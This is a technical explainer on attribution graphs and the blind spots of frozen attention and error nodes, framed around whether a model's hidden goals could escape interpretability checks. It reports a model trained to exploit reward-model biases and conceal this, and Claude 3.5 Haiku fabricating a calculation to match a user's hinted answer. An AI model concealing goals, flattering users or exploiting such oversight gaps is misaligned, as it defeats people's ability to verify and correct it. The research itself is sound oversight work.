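# What attribution graphs leave unexplained about attention, and whether a model's goals could act there unseen

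## How attention works and how an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at a particular output. Its nodes stand for pieces of the prompt, concepts active inside the model and candidate next words, and its edges measure how strongly one node drove another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced these graphs in March 2025. A graph can show that a model used one passage of its prompt without showing why it used that passage rather than another. How much this leaves unexplained, and whether a model's goals could influence the choice unseen, depends on the details of attention, the part of the model that carries information from one word to another.

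### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and produces one new token at a time. Almost all current language models are transformers. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside such models, mostly describe transformers in terms set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

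The model starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, the token's embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer contains several attention heads, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which is a block of artificial neurons. If $x_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$, one layer does this:

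$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_t;\; x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

$$x_t^{\text{next}} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote. A layer can still cancel old information by writing its negative. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

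The MLP term depends only on the current position, while the attention term depends on all positions up to and including the current one. Information can therefore move between positions only through attention heads, so anything a model uses from an earlier passage when it writes a later word must have passed through at least one head.

### One attention head in numbers

A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and works in a small space of its own, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. At the position that is to receive information, the head computes a query, $q = W_Q x$. At that position and every earlier one it computes a key, $k = W_K x$. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score for that pair of positions:

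$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$$

A function called softmax then converts the scores for position $i$ into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. (Most models first divide the scores by a constant, which doesn't affect the logic.) The head also computes a value at each position, $v = W_V x$, averages the values using the weights, multiplies the result by $W_O$, and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$.

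Suppose a made-up attention head with two dimensions operates at "she" in the text "Maria paid Tom. Then she". We assume it can attend only to "Maria" and "Tom". The first entry of a key is large for women's names, the second is large for recent words, and the query at "she" is (2, 1).

| | "Maria" | "Tom" |
|---|---|---|
| Key | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Attention score | 3 | 1 |
| Exponential of the score | 20.1 | 2.7 |
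| Weight in the attention pattern | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Value | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |

The weighted average of the values is (3.52, 0.48), so the head brings mostly "Maria" information to "she". If the query changes to (0.5, 1) while the keys and values at both names stay the same, the scores become 0.75 and 1, the weights become 0.44 and 0.56, and the average becomes (1.75, 2.25). The head now brings more "Tom" information than "Maria" information.

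Softmax also makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores. With the original query, changing Tom's key to (0, 3) would raise Tom's score to 3, equal to Maria's. Maria's weight would then fall from 0.88 to 0.50, even though Maria's key and score had not changed.

### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The four matrices only ever act in pairs. Writing out the score gives

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

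so the query and key weights together determine where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this pair the QK circuit. The value and output weights, in the product $W_O W_V$, determine what the head copies from a position once it attends there, and this is the OV circuit. (Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. As Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, note, scores in those models include positional information that is not in the residual stream.)

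This separation can cause errors in a model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues studied very small models with one layer of attention and no MLPs, and found heads that helped complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Such a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". What it copies from "keep" does not depend on the word it copies to, so it raises both words in both places, which also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. The researchers often saw these kinds of errors in the weights.

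Elhage and colleagues also proposed a thought experiment that attribution graphs are based on. The model runs twice on the same input. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns as constants. In the second run each head is linear, so doubling the value vector at "Maria" doubles what "Maria" contributes at "she". In an attention-only model, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens. Freezing attention this way splits understanding a transformer into two tasks, explaining what the model does given its attention patterns and explaining the patterns themselves.

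### Features and transcoders

The MLPs are harder to interpret because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Researchers get around this with dictionary learning, training an auxiliary network to rewrite the model's dense activity as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and it often matches something a person would recognise, such as a place name, a language or a legal context.

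The best-known dictionary method is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce a vector of activations from a small number of features. It describes which features are present before and after an MLP, but the influence of one feature on another through the MLP itself changes from input to input. So a researcher might find that a "Polish surname" feature matters for some later feature on one prompt and still not know whether English surnames would have the same effect.

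Transcoders remove this obstacle by imitating the MLP itself. Others had proposed the idea, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked it out. Given the MLP's input $x$, a transcoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $\text{TC}(x)$ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on the total activation $\|z\|_1$ that keeps most features at zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it writes out in proportion to its activation.

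With transcoders in place, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, and the dot product can be computed from the weights alone, so Dunefsky and colleagues could learn a good deal about a feature without looking at any text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, they computed which vocabulary tokens would activate it most, and the list began with "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder, so using transcoders did not seem to make features harder to interpret. They also traced contributions through attention heads, but only through the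 OV circuit, treating the attention weight simply as a multiplier.

Features also make it easier to say what heads do, and Chris Olah used them to describe the OV and QK circuits in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). A copying head's OV circuit turns a feature for X into a feature for "say X", while a previous-token head's OV circuit turns it into a feature for "the previous token was X". Heads with similar OV circuits can still do different jobs because their QK circuits select different positions. An induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before, has the same sort of OV circuit as a copying head, but when the current token is X, its QK circuit makes it attend to positions whose preceding token was X.

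### Cross-layer transcoders

Anthropic's graphs use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. An ordinary transcoder has one layer's MLP to imitate. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones. In the notation of Ameisen and colleagues, the feature activations at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

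where JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers together with a sparsity penalty:

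$$L = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The tanh function levels off at one, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty depends mostly on how many features are active. The team trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. On an average token, about 88 features are active in the research model's largest CLT and about 235 in Haiku's.

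Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are used because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders represent each round of amplification with a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. In graphs of a single capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

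CLTs take a lot of compute and storage to train, though less than they used to. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 processors, after compressing about 20 terabytes of stored activations to around 4. Per-layer transcoders are still common in open work.

### From replacement model to graph

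Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs with the CLT's reconstructions and call the result the replacement model. Its attention heads run as normal. Without correction, small errors feed into later layers and the replacement model drifts away from the original. Even the best version for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add a constant equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before reading it) at their values on that prompt. The resulting model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly. Because these adjustments guarantee the match, it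 does not establish that the two models use the same mechanism.

The graph has four types of node:

- **Embedding nodes**, one for each token of the prompt.
- **Feature nodes**, one for each feature active at a given position.
- **Error nodes**, which hold the part of each MLP output that the features failed to reconstruct. They send edges out but receive none.
- **Output nodes**, for the likeliest next tokens. In the open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe, these are the top ten candidates or as many as make up 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer.

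*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that also takes images, but defines its graphs without error nodes.

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the "virtual weight" between the two in the local replacement model. To get the virtual weight, one follows every linear path from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. A path can move up the residual stream, which changes nothing, or pass through an attention head, which multiplies by that head's OV circuit and by the frozen attention weight. Summing over the layers the source writes to gives

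$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ collects all the paths from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. In practice, a single backward pass from each target, with the nonlinear parts held constant, gives all of that target's incoming edges.

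In the example of the head at "she", suppose a feature for "woman's name" is active at "Maria" with strength 10, and its only path to some feature at "she" runs through this head. Suppose too that the source feature's decoder vector, after passing through the OV circuit, has a dot product of 0.25 with the target feature's encoder vector. With an attention weight of 0.88, the virtual weight is 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.22, and the edge is 10 × 0.22 = 2.2. With the alternative query, the attention weight would have been 0.44 and the edge 1.1. In both cases the attention weight is a given number in the calculation, and no edge in the graph leads to it.

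All the edges into a feature, plus any fixed bias terms, add up to its preactivation, the number that goes into JumpReLU. This exact accounting is the main attraction of the design, and it depends partly on freezing the attention patterns. The open tools freeze them too, and Draye and colleagues list attributions for attention as future work.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To cut a graph down, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output through all paths, direct and indirect. They take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to every node sum to one. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, the total influence along paths of any length is

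$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If a node supplies half the input to a second node, and the second supplies 40% of the input to the output, the first has an influence of 0.2 through that path. The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps those that together account for about 80% of it, then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. *circuit-tracer* uses the same thresholds by default and supports open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of around 500. Ameisen and colleagues say the thresholds are arbitrary, and the choice affects the size of the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph had 236 nodes at a threshold of 95% and 55 at 80%.

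Researchers still have to interpret what is left of the graph. They label each feature by looking at texts that activate it, and they group features that play the same role into "supernodes". For example, on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers merge them because all that matters here is that the word starts with D. This step is slow and partly a matter of judgement. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to automate it with a language model, but the work so far covers only one model and 15 reference graphs, and the grouping procedure ignores which layer and token a feature belongs to.

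### Checking a graph by perturbation

A graph describes the local replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. The standard test is to change a feature inside the original model and see whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, gives a simple example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". It also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside this two-step route. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features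 led the model to give completions that were not capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland led it to answer "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence because it predicts a specific new answer. Other perturbation results are weaker evidence. In their usual procedure, Ameisen and colleagues compute the changed MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, hold them fixed, and run the rest of the model. They also freeze the attention patterns. If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A is then almost bound to weaken B, since the experiment repeats the arithmetic that produced the edge. The effects further along, on the output and on a feature C that depends on B, are more informative. On 20 prompts, the researchers found a respectable rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in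 the graph and the effect of removing the first from the model. But because attention stays frozen throughout, the tests leave out any effect that a feature has by changing where the model attends.

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why people who check a model's aims use these graphs

A model's own description of its reasoning can be wrong, and a model with something to hide might give a false description on purpose. People who want to verify a model's goals would therefore like evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says. Lindsey and colleagues tried their method on a model that other researchers had trained to please the known biases of reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and to keep quiet about it. One feature for these biases was active in all 100 of the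 short test dialogues, whatever their subject. In one of the biases, reward models supposedly liked poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

In that model the goal appeared as features, which an attribution graph can show. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it could not do, five times the cosine of a large number, and added that a person had worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote down 0.8 for the cosine. According to the graph, it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. The graph traced the flow of information from the hint to the answer, but did not show why the model had attended to the hint. The researchers guessed that features related to flattery or to the use of hints were responsible, but could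 not check this because their method does not trace the causes of attention patterns.

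## What is lost when attention patterns are frozen

An attention head's output depends on the values it reads and on how much weight it gives each one. The edges of an attribution graph include only the influence that runs through the values, so the graph of the cosine example could not show why the model attended to the hint.

### The missing term

Leaving aside the output matrix $W_O$, which only multiplies the result, the output of a head at position $i$ is

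$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Suppose a feature somewhere earlier in the model becomes slightly more active. By the product rule of calculus, the head's output changes by

$$\delta o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\delta v_j \;+\; \sum_j \delta A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The first sum contains the changes in the values with the attention pattern held fixed, and the second contains the changes in the pattern with the values held fixed. Freezing attention sets every $\delta A_{ij}$ to zero, which removes the second sum and keeps the first.

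The deleted sum contains everything that the QK circuit does. A score changes when either the query or the key changes, and softmax turns the changes in scores into changes in weights:

$$\delta s_{ij} = \delta q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot \delta k_j, \qquad \delta A_{ij} = A_{ij}\Big(\delta s_{ij} - \sum_m A_{im}\,\delta s_{im}\Big)$$

A position therefore gains weight only if its score rises by more than the weighted average.

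The made-up head at "she" shows how large the deleted sum can be. Its query was (2, 1). "Maria" had a weight of 0.88 and a value of (4, 0), and "Tom" had a weight of 0.12 and a value of (0, 4). Suppose a feature at "Maria" becomes slightly stronger, adding 0.1 to the first entry of both the key and the value there.

| | Change in "Maria" information | Change in "Tom" information |
|---|---|---|
| Values change, pattern fixed (kept) | +0.088 | 0 |
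| Pattern changes, values fixed (dropped) | +0.084 | −0.084 |
| Sum of the two terms | +0.172 | −0.084 |
| Exact change, with everything recomputed | +0.168 | −0.078 |

(The last two rows differ slightly because the product rule is exact only for very small changes.) With attention frozen, the calculation leaves out about half the gain in "Maria" information and all the loss in "Tom" information.

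If a feature acts only on a head's query, the graph omits its entire effect through that head. In the earlier version of this example, changing the query from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1) made the head bring more "Tom" information than "Maria" information. Neither value changed, so the kept term is zero. If one feature at "she" had caused the change in the query, its edge through this head would be zero, even though the feature determined which name the head brought more information about.

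Restoring the missing derivative would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the scores for two positions are 10 and 0. The first position then has a weight of 0.99995, and a small change in either score barely affects it. But if a single feature supplied the whole score of 10, removing that feature would cut the weight to 0.5. A derivative taken at the original pattern would make the feature look almost irrelevant. The method that Kamath and colleagues later built to explain attention works on the scores before softmax, where this flattening does not occur.

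### Why researchers freeze attention anyway

Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention patterns so that the edges into a feature add up exactly to its preactivation, which gives each edge a definite meaning. If the preactivation is 5, for example, the edges might be 3, 2.5 and −0.5.

There is no equally natural way to divide an attention score among single features. In the example, the score of 3 for "Maria" is the first entry of the query, 2, times the first entry of the key, 1.5. Setting either entry to zero lowers the score by 3, so if we credit each entry with the drop its removal causes, the credits add up to 6 for a score of 3. Dividing the attention weight is harder still, because softmax makes the weight on "Maria" also depend on the key at "Tom".

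One could instead assign credit to pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. But with 100 active features at each position, there would be 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Ordinary edges take much less computation, and the amount grows only in proportion to the number of active features.

Freezing attention patterns is also harmless if the question is only how information got from the prompt to the output, given where the heads attended. The edges show this precisely, apart from the transcoder's errors. Freezing becomes a problem when someone treats the answer as a full explanation of the output.

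Readers can easily overlook that an attribution graph leaves attention patterns unexplained, because it has error nodes for what the transcoder missed but no nodes for unexplained attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give each graph a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to its important nodes comes from something other than error nodes. A graph could therefore have a perfect score and explain none of its attention patterns. Their broader test of the local replacement model doesn't detect the omission either, because it compares how that model and the original respond to the same perturbations with attention frozen in both.

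### Which head carried the edge

Kamath and colleagues point out that the graphs also don't show which heads carried each edge. Every head has its own QK circuit, so a researcher has to know which head moved a piece of information before they can find out why it moved.

The graph can't easily provide this, because an edge may span many layers. At each layer, information can either stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads. Ameisen and colleagues write the total effect as a sum over paths $p$, where each path is a product of steps:

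$$J = \sum_{p} \prod_{i} \pi_i, \qquad \pi_i = \begin{cases} I & \text{residual stream} \\ A^{h_i}\, W_O^{h_i} W_V^{h_i} & \text{head } h_i \end{cases}$$

Here $I$ leaves the vector unchanged and $A^{h_i}$ is the frozen attention weight for that step. With $H$ heads per layer and $L$ layers between two features, there are $(H+1)^L$ possible sequences of steps. Eight heads per layer give 81 sequences across two layers, 59,049 across five and about 3.5 billion across ten. There are even more paths than sequences, because information that passes through several heads can go through different intermediate tokens.

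A backward pass computes the total across paths without listing them. Similarly, we can work out (1 + 2 + 3) × (1 + 4 + 5) = 60 without writing out the nine products, but we can't tell from the 60 alone what each product contributed. Contributions can also cancel. If one head adds 3 to a feature's input and another subtracts 2.9, the edge is only 0.1, and pruning may well remove it even though both heads have large effects.

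Cross-layer transcoders don't help, because they replace the MLPs and leave the attention heads as they are. They may even make the problem worse, since Lindsey and colleagues observe that they make edges that skip layers much more prominent, and the longest edges have the most paths. Kamath and colleagues eventually avoided the problem by putting features at every layer, so that no edge runs through a chain of heads.

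### "Aunt Sally" and induction heads

One test prompt begins "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and stops partway through its second sentence, at "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed, edges run directly from features at the word "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. The graph shows that the model produced "Sally" because the name appeared earlier in the prompt, but it doesn't show why the model copied that word instead of "visiting" or "sad", which also appeared earlier.

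Researchers already had a better explanation for completions of this kind, at least in small models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit in which an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which is why models with a single layer don't have it. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, it would work like this:

1. At "Sally", a previous-token head attends to "Aunt", the word before. It adds the information "the previous token was Aunt" to the residual stream at "Sally".
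2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches any position whose previous token was "Aunt". The key at "Sally" matches, so "Sally" gets a high attention score.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Sally" to the final position and raises its logit.

Only the third step appears in the graph as an explanation of the output. The previous-token head affects the output by changing a key, and the query-key match affects only the attention pattern, so both effects belong to the dropped term.

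Suppose we replace the first "Aunt" with "Uncle". In a model that relied entirely on this circuit, the match would disappear and the induction head would no longer single out "Sally". If we froze attention at the original pattern, the head would still copy "Sally". Pruning can make the omission worse. If a "previous token was Aunt" feature affects the output only through that key, it has no path to the output in the graph, and the pruning algorithm deletes it.

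The two-head explanation is better established for small models than for one like Haiku. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. They had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context in small attention-only models, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Kamath and colleagues later looked at Haiku's attention scores on this prompt and found that features for the names of aunts and uncles helped direct attention to "Sally", so the mechanism there involves more than matching one repeated word. Still, the older work at least addressed why the head attends to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, by comparison, their result "might even be seen as a kind of regression".

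Anyone who knows about induction heads can make a good guess at what the "Aunt Sally" graph leaves out. Guessing is much harder on other prompts. For one multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to the option's label but didn't show how the model picked the right option.

### A word with almost no influence

Frozen attention can also make part of a prompt look unimportant. In the graph for the "National Digital Analytics Group" acronym, three main paths lead to "DAG" from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path promotes the first letter of its word in the right place. "National" has minimal influence on the output in this graph.

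One explanation is that "National" had nothing left to contribute, since the prompt already contains the N, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly influences attention patterns. To continue the acronym, the model has to keep track of which words it has already used, and matching the "N" to "National" might help its heads attend to the words that follow.

The published graph is consistent with both explanations, and the perturbation experiments on this prompt can't distinguish them because they held attention patterns fixed. A better test would suppress the "National" features, let the attention patterns change, and check whether the heads still attend to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Without a test like that, a missing or weak edge in any attribution graph may mean that the source didn't matter or that it mattered by influencing where the heads attended.

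### How often this matters

Ameisen and colleagues report "many cases" in which the missing attention computation makes their graphs "essentially useless", but they don't give a number. The closest figure is an estimate by Lindsey and colleagues that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. Attention can't be blamed for all of the other three quarters. Graphs also fail because of large error nodes, because an important feature was inactive and so didn't appear, or because the result is too complicated to understand, and nobody has published how often each cause is responsible.

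The published examples are probably easier for the method than typical prompts, because the team deliberately focused on cases where attention was not central to the computation. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, there are few words to attend to, and the interesting part is getting from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A long document with conflicting instructions would be a very different test.

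There is some evidence that attention often plays a fairly simple role, but it comes from graphs that already leave out any influence through keys. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that in many pruned graphs, the final token has nodes at every layer while earlier tokens have them only in the early layers. They take this to mean that the model fetches information from earlier tokens early on and does most of the remaining computation at the final position. If so, a graph could capture much of the interesting computation even with attention frozen. But if a late-layer feature at an earlier token served only to attract attention to that token, pruning would have removed it, and the graph would have the same shape.

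Lindsey and colleagues say that when their method is used to check whether a model is safe, there is a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that matters, so failing to find a problem should reassure people only slightly.

### Frozen attention in 2026

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a way to explain attention scores and hoped that others would add it to the open-source tools. A year later, researchers still commonly built attribution graphs without it.

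Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for hidden planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models, partly because a model that can plan without writing its plans down might be able to scheme undetected. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activates features for "accountant" and so produces "an" instead of "a". Hanna and Ameisen describe the effects in their graphs as exact, but "conditional on the model's attention patterns and layer normalization denominators". Freezing the attention patterns barely weakens their main finding, because the "accountant" features and the choice of "an" are at the same token, but it limits what the graph can show about how the model got from "financial records" to "accountant", since that step needs information from earlier tokens.

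The problem is more serious in models that combine text and images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* freezes attention in Gemma-3-4B, which represents each image as 256 tokens alongside the text. The paper supplements its graphs with maps of the image regions that receive the most attention in the model's vision encoder, the component that processes the image first. These maps don't show what caused the encoder to attend to those regions.

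In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) extended the approach to FLUX.1, a diffusion model that generates an image by removing noise in steps. The part of the model they studied processes text and image tokens in separate streams, which interact only through attention. Their graphs take the attention weights as given, so they can trace a word's influence to a particular patch of the image but can't show why it went to that patch and not another.

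The graphs were still useful. Changing the features identified in them corrected the model's habitual colour for an object more often than changing the target feature alone. Mazur and colleagues let the model's attention layers run as normal during these interventions, which makes the tests more realistic than ones with frozen attention, but also harder to interpret. If changing a feature has the predicted effect on the image, some of that effect may come through changes in attention that the graph leaves out.

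Freezing probably remains so common partly because researchers share software. Hanna and Ameisen used the open-source *circuit-tracer* library, and so did *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), which applies circuit tracing to linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a model's activations. That paper also treats attention as a constant.

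## Error nodes and unfaithful replacements

When researchers freeze attention, they know what they have left out and can still look up every query, key and attention weight, even though the graph doesn't trace them. An error node marks a different kind of gap, where an MLP computed something that the transcoder's features could not express. A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's output by a method the model doesn't use, in which case no error node appears.

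### Why a trace ends at an error node

An error node has no incoming edges because the error comes from a subtraction, $\varepsilon = y - \hat{y}$, and nothing in the local replacement model computes it. The missing part of the MLP's output did have causes in the original model, but researchers can't trace them through the MLP without features.

An error can be small overall and still matter a lot to one feature. Suppose an MLP outputs (3, 1) and the features reconstruct (3, 0). The error, (0, 1), has a tenth of the output's squared length. But if a later feature depends only on the second entry, all of its input from this MLP comes from the error node.

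### Scoring a graph

Besides the completeness score, Ameisen and colleagues give each graph a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features alone. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out both, using the matrix $B$ of total influence along all paths:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{\text{tokens } k} B_{t,k}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

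Here $t$ is the output node, $v$ runs over the features and the output itself (which gets a weight of one), and $f_v$ is the share of $v$'s input that doesn't come from error nodes.

Take a made-up graph with one token, two features and one output. Each row shows where a node gets its input.

| | Token | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
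| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Output | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The token influences the output through feature 1 alone (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32) and through both features in turn (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20), so the replacement score is 0.52. For completeness, feature 1 has an influence of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 on the output, and feature 2 has 0.5. The score is

$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.9}{0.65 + 0.5 + 1} = 0.78$$

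The replacement score is lower than completeness because it counts only paths with no error nodes. In a chain where every node gets 90% of its input from the previous node and the rest from an error node, completeness is 0.9 at any length, but the replacement score falls to 0.81 after two steps and 0.48 after seven.

Graphs with shorter paths tend to get higher replacement scores. For one prompt that the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The CLT's shorter paths probably explain much of the gap in replacement scores, so that gap is only weak evidence that the CLT is closer to what the model did.

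Pruning lowers the scores further because the nodes it removes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, reducing the threshold from 95% to the default 80% cut completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

### How much the features miss

The first CLTs were fairly rough. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their 18-layer model's largest CLT and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's. They also reported next-token agreement of about 50%, on a hard test that included only tokens the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

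Researchers perturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The gap between the models then grew from layer to layer. The changes diverged much more in size than in direction, and larger dictionaries made this worse. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the difference in size. A graph's predictions are thus more reliable a few layers downstream of a feature than across the whole model.

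Next-token agreement depends so heavily on the prompts that it is a poor measure of progress. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 59% for a CLT on GPT-2 small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on a narrow set of prompts about one kind of task.

Zhuo and colleagues made a more careful comparison in November 2026 by training several CLTs on the same model, Qwen3-8B. Their own design keeps the 360 strongest features for each token, wherever in the 36 layers they are. They compared it with a design that keeps exactly ten features per layer and with one that uses JumpReLU, the activation function in Anthropic's CLTs.

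| | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 360 overall | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Ten per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

The gains are modest. JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its extra active features. Comparing replacement scores is therefore risky unless the graphs have similar numbers of features.

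The errors also vary by layer. With ten features per layer, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in the middle of the model (layers 15 to 19). Doubling the dictionary size lowered the overall unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend held well beyond the tested range, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

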